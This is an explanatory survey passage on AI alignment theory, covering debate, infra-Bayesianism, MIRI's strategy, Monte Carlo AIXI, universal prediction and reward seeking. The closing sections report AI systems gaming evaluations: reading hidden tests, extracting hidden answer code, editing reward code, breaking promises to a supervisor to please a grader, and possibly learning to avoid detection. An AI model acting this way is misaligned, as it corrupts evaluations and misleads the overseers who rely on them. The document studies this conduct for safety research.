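Traps normally rule out such guarantees. But in Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an advisor who avoids traps choose an action for it. The agent does this only when it cannot rule out that its own choice would be disastrous, and it learns which actions are safe by watching the advisor. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this agent without assuming that the environment has no traps. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

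Kosoy and Alexander Appel also developed infra-Bayesianism, for agents too small to have an exact hypothesis about the whole world. In this theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability assignments, and the agent maximises its expected utility in the worst case within the set. Suppose the agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. In the worst case, a bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.3, so the agent prefers the heads bet to a guaranteed payment of 0.35, but prefers that payment to the tails bet. The agent can learn the part of the world it has a hypothesis about and remain cautious about the rest, which is one way to loosen the grain-of-truth requirement.

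Kosoy's agenda addresses the objection about limited computation more directly than MIRI's earlier work did. It does not yet answer Dewey's objection, because its theorems concern algorithms much simpler than the systems companies build, and few people use its mathematics.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address the practical problem of how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person with limited time decides who won.

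Suppose the question is whether White can force a win in a game with 100 moves left and ten legal moves at each turn. There are 10^100 ways to continue, too many for the judge to check. In the debate, the system that answers yes plays White and the other plays Black, so the judge only has to follow one game of 100 moves and see whether White wins. The system with the correct answer can always secure the result that supports it, however its opponent plays.

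Irving and his co-authors use complexity theory to state how much this helps. A judge who is limited to polynomial time and hears from a single system can settle problems in the class NP, where every correct "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check. With two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. The result matters only if the judge's computing power is limited, because an unlimited judge could find the answer alone.

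The original result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation, so a real system might not find the winning argument even if it is honest. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras reduced the computation required in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). The basic idea is that one debater writes out every step of a long calculation, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks that step. An honest debater has to do only about as much work as the calculation itself, even if its opponent can do exponentially more.

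A dishonest debater can still split a false claim into many plausible parts, at least one of them wrong, so that nobody can find the error in a practical amount of time. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in these estimates do not change the conclusion much.

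The theorems about debate come closer to practice because developers can train systems to debate and measure what happens. Their aim is narrower, however. They establish when a judge will reach the right answer under the rules of the debate, and do not cover what a system might do outside it. They also assume that training produces debaters who play well and that people judge single steps reliably.

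### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI itself moved away from this research in stages. In its 2018 update, it announced new lines of work that it had begun the year before. These involved more software engineering, and MIRI would not publish their results by default. It also continued its research on agent foundations. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the new work had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort.

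MIRI's January 2024 mission and strategy update put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI wanted an international agreement between governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and had become more pessimistic about technical alignment research succeeding in time without one. Later that year it parted with its agent foundations team. It later published a research agenda on governance, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

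MIRI kept its premise about understanding. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares still argue that developers do not understand the systems they train and that this makes superintelligence extremely dangerous. But MIRI no longer expected theorists to supply that understanding soon enough. The forum critic had similarly warned in 2015 that the theory would not be finished in time, although MIRI turned to politics rather than to engineering, as he had wanted.

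People also disagree about how dangerous the earlier plan was. In the discussion of *What just happened*, one participant objects that MIRI had long planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and that more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have paid for the attempt. Another asks for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, and adds that the plan was in any case the kind that "failed gracefully". Its first step was to solve agent foundations, so when that proved too hard, no dangerous system had been built. This is a reason to think the plan was safe, but it does not make the theory more useful.

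The argument about usefulness continued after MIRI left the field. In a 2025 exchange, a critic compared agent foundations, which studies ideal minds that nobody can test, with string theory, which studies energies that no experiment can reach. The critic thought researchers in both fields used the real world mainly to fit their models to it afterwards. Defenders answered that much of agent foundations does not study idealised superintelligence, and one cited a prediction about language models that experiments had apparently borne out.

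A commenter on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* argues that the field's lack of experiments is unavoidable. Nobody can do empirical work on superintelligence before it exists, and it may be too late to experiment afterwards, so people need theories that go beyond what they can test. But a theory is no more likely to be right because it cannot be tested. A mathematician who works on other parts of AI safety offers a more modest defence. He pictures alignment as a series of problems, each of which must be solved before the next can be faced, and expects today's intuitions to be worth little beyond the first few. Mathematics might then be a better guide than intuition, as it was when physicists began to study very small scales. However, those physicists could check their mathematics against measurements, while agent foundations researchers can do so only where their theories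 also apply to weaker systems.

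## How far the models describe AI systems that have been built

AIXI searches through possible futures, predicts them with a universal prior, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. People have since built systems that plan, predict and learn from reward, so researchers can compare AIXI with real systems in all three respects.

### Planning: Monte Carlo AIXI

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues (2009) introduced what they describe as the first approximation of AIXI that a computer could feasibly run. The agent replaces AIXI's sum over all programs with a mixture of much simpler models, and replaces its exhaustive search with sampling.

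The simpler models are prediction suffix trees, which use the latest few bits of the history to choose an estimate for the next bit. The smallest tree ignores the history and keeps a single count of ones and zeros. A larger one keeps separate counts for when the last bit was 0 and when it was 1. If a count has nine ones and one zero, the estimated probability of another 1 is (9 + ½)/(10 + 1), or about 0.86.

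There are 5 possible trees that use at most the last two bits, 26 for three bits and 677 for four, and the number roughly squares with each further bit. A method called context tree weighting still calculates the exact Bayesian average over all of them, giving more weight to smaller trees, in time proportional to the maximum depth.

To plan, the agent simulates possible futures by drawing percepts from this mixture and averages the reward that follows each action. It runs more simulations of actions that look good or that it has rarely tried. With enough simulations, the averages approach the values that an exhaustive search of the same model would give.

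Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems. It knew none of the rules in advance.

| Task | Average reward per cycle | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended tiger | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
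| Noughts and crosses | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

These scores are optimal or nearly so. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent did at least as well as two other general-purpose learners on every task.

The tiger problem shows why planning has to account for information. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other gains 10. Listening deducts 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening the indicated door has an expected reward of −6.5 after listening once and about 6.7 after two results that agree. In the extended version, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and must stand up before it opens a door. On this version,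 the full agent averaged 3.97, while a planner that used the same model without building a search tree averaged −0.97.

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent had no map and could sense only the walls around it, ghosts and food in its line of sight, and the smell of nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and more simulations. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with nothing in view.

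Veness and colleagues identify two main limits. The agent does badly if a shallow tree over recent bits cannot predict its environment, and they consider it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. In Pac-Man, each cycle adds 26 bits to the history, so the tree's maximum depth of 96 bits covers fewer than four cycles. That is too few to remember the layout of a maze, which may explain the agent's trouble in corridors.

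The other limit is exploration. Its benefit may come much later, and in Pac-Man the agent could look only four cycles ahead. Four cycles allow up to 2^104 (about 2 × 10^31) different futures, and the agent sampled 500 of them per move. The researchers therefore had to add random exploration. The probability of a random move began at 99.99% and was still about 37% after 100,000 cycles.

Later direct approximations of AIXI have handled only small or specially structured problems. In 2022, for example, Ng and two colleagues replaced the latest bits of the history with features defined in formal logic, and used the resulting agent to control simulated epidemics. DeepMind's MuZero (2019), which also separates learning from planning, was far more successful. It runs a tree search on a learned model, and it mastered Go, chess and many Atari video games. But its model is a single neural network rather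 than a weighted mixture of hypotheses, so its success supports AIXI's separation of learning from planning more than it supports AIXI's prior.

### Prediction: networks trained on random programs

Large neural networks have revived interest in the universal prior. Ebtekar and Cohen write that AIXI can be seen as idealising these networks' bias towards simplicity, and they therefore consider it a suitable model of advanced agents.

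The argument starts from how a network learns to predict sequences. The network gives each possible next symbol a probability, and training reduces its average log loss. The loss on one symbol is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. Suppose that 80% of the training sequences with a certain beginning come from program A and 20% from program B, and that the two programs disagree about the next symbol. If the network gives A's symbol a probability of 0.5, its average loss is 1 bit. At 0.99 the loss is 1.34 bits. The loss is lowest at 0.8, A's share of these sequences, where it is 0.72 bits.

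The network's best prediction is the one a Bayesian with the correct prior would make, even though nobody tells the network that programs generated its training sequences. If those sequences came from a universal machine fed with coin flips, a perfectly trained network would reproduce Solomonoff's predictions.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a finite version of this. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and stopped each after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. They then trained five kinds of network, in three sizes each, on 64 million of these outputs.

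Nobody can calculate the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper bound on it. If a program of n bits produces a sequence, the predictor gives that program a weight of 2^−n, so its loss on the sequence is at most n bits. All the networks had a lower average loss than this bound, and larger ones generally did better. However, the bound is loose because many other programs may produce the same sequence.

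A stricter test used data from random sources for which context tree weighting, the prediction method in Monte Carlo AIXI, is optimal. The largest Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, matched it. But the Transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. This is a serious departure from Solomonoff's ideal predictor, whose total expected error stays bounded however long the sequence is. Training on random programs helped only a little with other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

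*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports stronger transfer from a model trained only on synthetic data. When the model reads Wikipedia in one of six languages, its loss starts at 8 bits per byte, the same as random guessing. After a million bytes, the loss has fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. The same model also learns from examples to pick the larger of two three-digit numbers. After 8,192 examples, it is right 97% of the time when one number is half the other, but only 68% of the time when their ratio is 14 to 15. A short program can compare numbers exactly, so a close approximation of Solomonoff's predictor would probably have found the rule by then.

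Some engineers have used the theory more directly. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a neural network intended to approximate the best possible compression algorithm, which is equivalent to Solomonoff's predictor. The project was inspired by a prize that Hutter set up for compressing Wikipedia text.

### What a bias towards simplicity does not show

Neural networks seem to favour simple functions even before training. A network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output can represent up to 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If random weights made all of these equally likely, a billion random networks would almost certainly all compute different functions. In experiments that Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues published in 2018, simple functions appeared repeatedly. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider this bias very helpful for approximating Solomonoff's predictor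 from limited data.

A preference for simple functions is a much weaker property than Solomonoff's prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit. Simplicity also depends on the description language, which a neural network's architecture largely determines. Small differences in that language can greatly affect an agent. For example, Leike and Hutter needed a translation program of only 4 bits to make AIXI permanently dogmatic. A bias in prediction also does not determine what goals a system has.

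Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the comparison with Solomonoff induction altogether. Their experiment relies on a guarantee that every Bayesian mixture provides. If a mixture includes a predictor with weight w, the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, which is 3.32 bits for a weight of 0.1.

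The very simple predictor they chose estimates the next digit by counting how often each digit has occurred so far. They tested 26 versions of language models on digit sequences from a class of 177,591 small programs. After 24 digits, the best model trailed the counting method by 4.5 bits, the median model by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

The weight of 0.1 is arbitrary, and a mixture that gives the counting method a weight of 2^−13 may trail it by 13 bits. Over 256 digits, the three best models levelled off between 7 and 13 bits behind, as such a mixture would. Others kept falling further behind, which is evidence that they did not behave like a mixture that includes the counting method. However, the models had at most 35 billion parameters, and some ran with heavily rounded parameters. Zenil and his co-authors favour methods that construct explicit programs, and they exempt some recent frontier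 systems, which they say combine such methods with neural networks.

A network can also be very close to the ideal on average but far from it in a particular environment. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors whose expected total loss is within η bits of the ideal mixture's. Suppose η is 0.01, and one environment always begins with a string to which the mixture gives a probability of 2^−20. A predictor could match the mixture everywhere except after this string, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 10,485 digits. This adds at most 1 bit of loss per digit, and the string appears in only one case in 2^20, so the expected total stays within 0.01 bits of the mixture's. But in that one environment the string always appears, so the predictor always does no better than chance on those digits.

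Li and Teng prove that the excess error in an environment of weight w can be as high as the order of η/w, but no higher, while the average over all environments is only of the order of η. Good average performance therefore gives little assurance about rare situations, although the result concerns possible predictors and does not establish that ordinary training produces such extreme failures. An agent may seldom have had a chance to tamper with its reward during training, so its general accuracy is weak evidence of what it will predict when such a chance arises. The theory also supports the usual remedy of including more examples of rare but important tasks in the training data.

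### Reward: how often models cheat

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent uses a delusion box once it considers one likely enough to exist. Current systems have a less extreme version of this opportunity, because developers train and test them on tasks that a program scores, and a system can sometimes get a high score without doing the task as intended.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not measure the model's abilities reliably. METR usually measures a model by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. In another, it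 extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, which METR says did not change its conclusions.

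The cheating resembles what the theory predicts for reward-seeking agents, but it differs in two ways. First, a model that reads hidden tests still uses them to produce an answer that the scorer accepts, whereas an agent with a delusion box replaces the score itself. Second, AIXI receives a reward in every percept, but GPT-5.6 Sol had finished its training when METR tested it, so cheating could not bring it any reward. Training may have made such shortcuts habitual, or the model may have acted to satisfy a grader it believed was present.

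### Do trained agents want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that training an agent with reward need not make it value reward. During training, an algorithm uses reward to adjust the network, strengthening whatever computations led to high reward. Those computations need not involve any concept of reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward.

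AIXI is a reward optimizer by definition. Turner disputes only the claim that theorems about it apply to agents that acquire their goals through training. A 2024 experiment at Anthropic gives his view some support. Researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could exploit, then gave it a chance to edit the code that calculated its reward. The model edited the code in far fewer than 1% of trials.

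A later note to the essay limits the argument to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. It excludes Monte Carlo AIXI and MuZero because they search for actions with high predicted reward. This distinction may be hard to maintain, since a network trained by a model-free method could learn a planning procedure that aims at reward. Language models are also trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward that is already present.

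Such a goal is difficult to test for, because a model whose goal is to please the grader behaves identically to one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for telling the two apart, developed at Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then compare how the two copies behave in the same situation.

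Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because a model may recognise the test and choose what it thinks the testers want to see. Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader would not work, because the model might infer that its developers share the grader's preference and act on that. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a particular authority, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified that authority each time.

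They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest but has to break the promise to complete its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
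| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed only the grader would have a difference of 100 points, and one that followed only the leadership would have −100. By this measure, the late version was much closer to a reward seeker than the early one was. The 9% is especially relevant to Turner's definition because the late version usually gave up the task when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it believed that the leadership wanted the task done. However, Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, because both copies of the early version broke the promise less often than the original model had.

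Learning to cheat also seems to make models more sensitive to graders. When Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points before it was trained to cheat on tests and 86 points afterwards. This suggests that cheating is more than a collection of habits, which would probably not make a model follow new information about what the grader wants. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of the grader. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed it, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

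These results are evidence against the strongest version of Turner's claim, but they do not show that the models want reward for its own sake. Most of the tests involve programming, and models may behave differently elsewhere. None of the tests gave o3 a chance to take over the grader or alter its score. The method measures only whether a model follows what it believes the grader rewards, so it cannot distinguish a model that values approval in itself from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified.

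More training may not remove the tendency. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as a model with the intended goals, so training does not favour one over the other. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.
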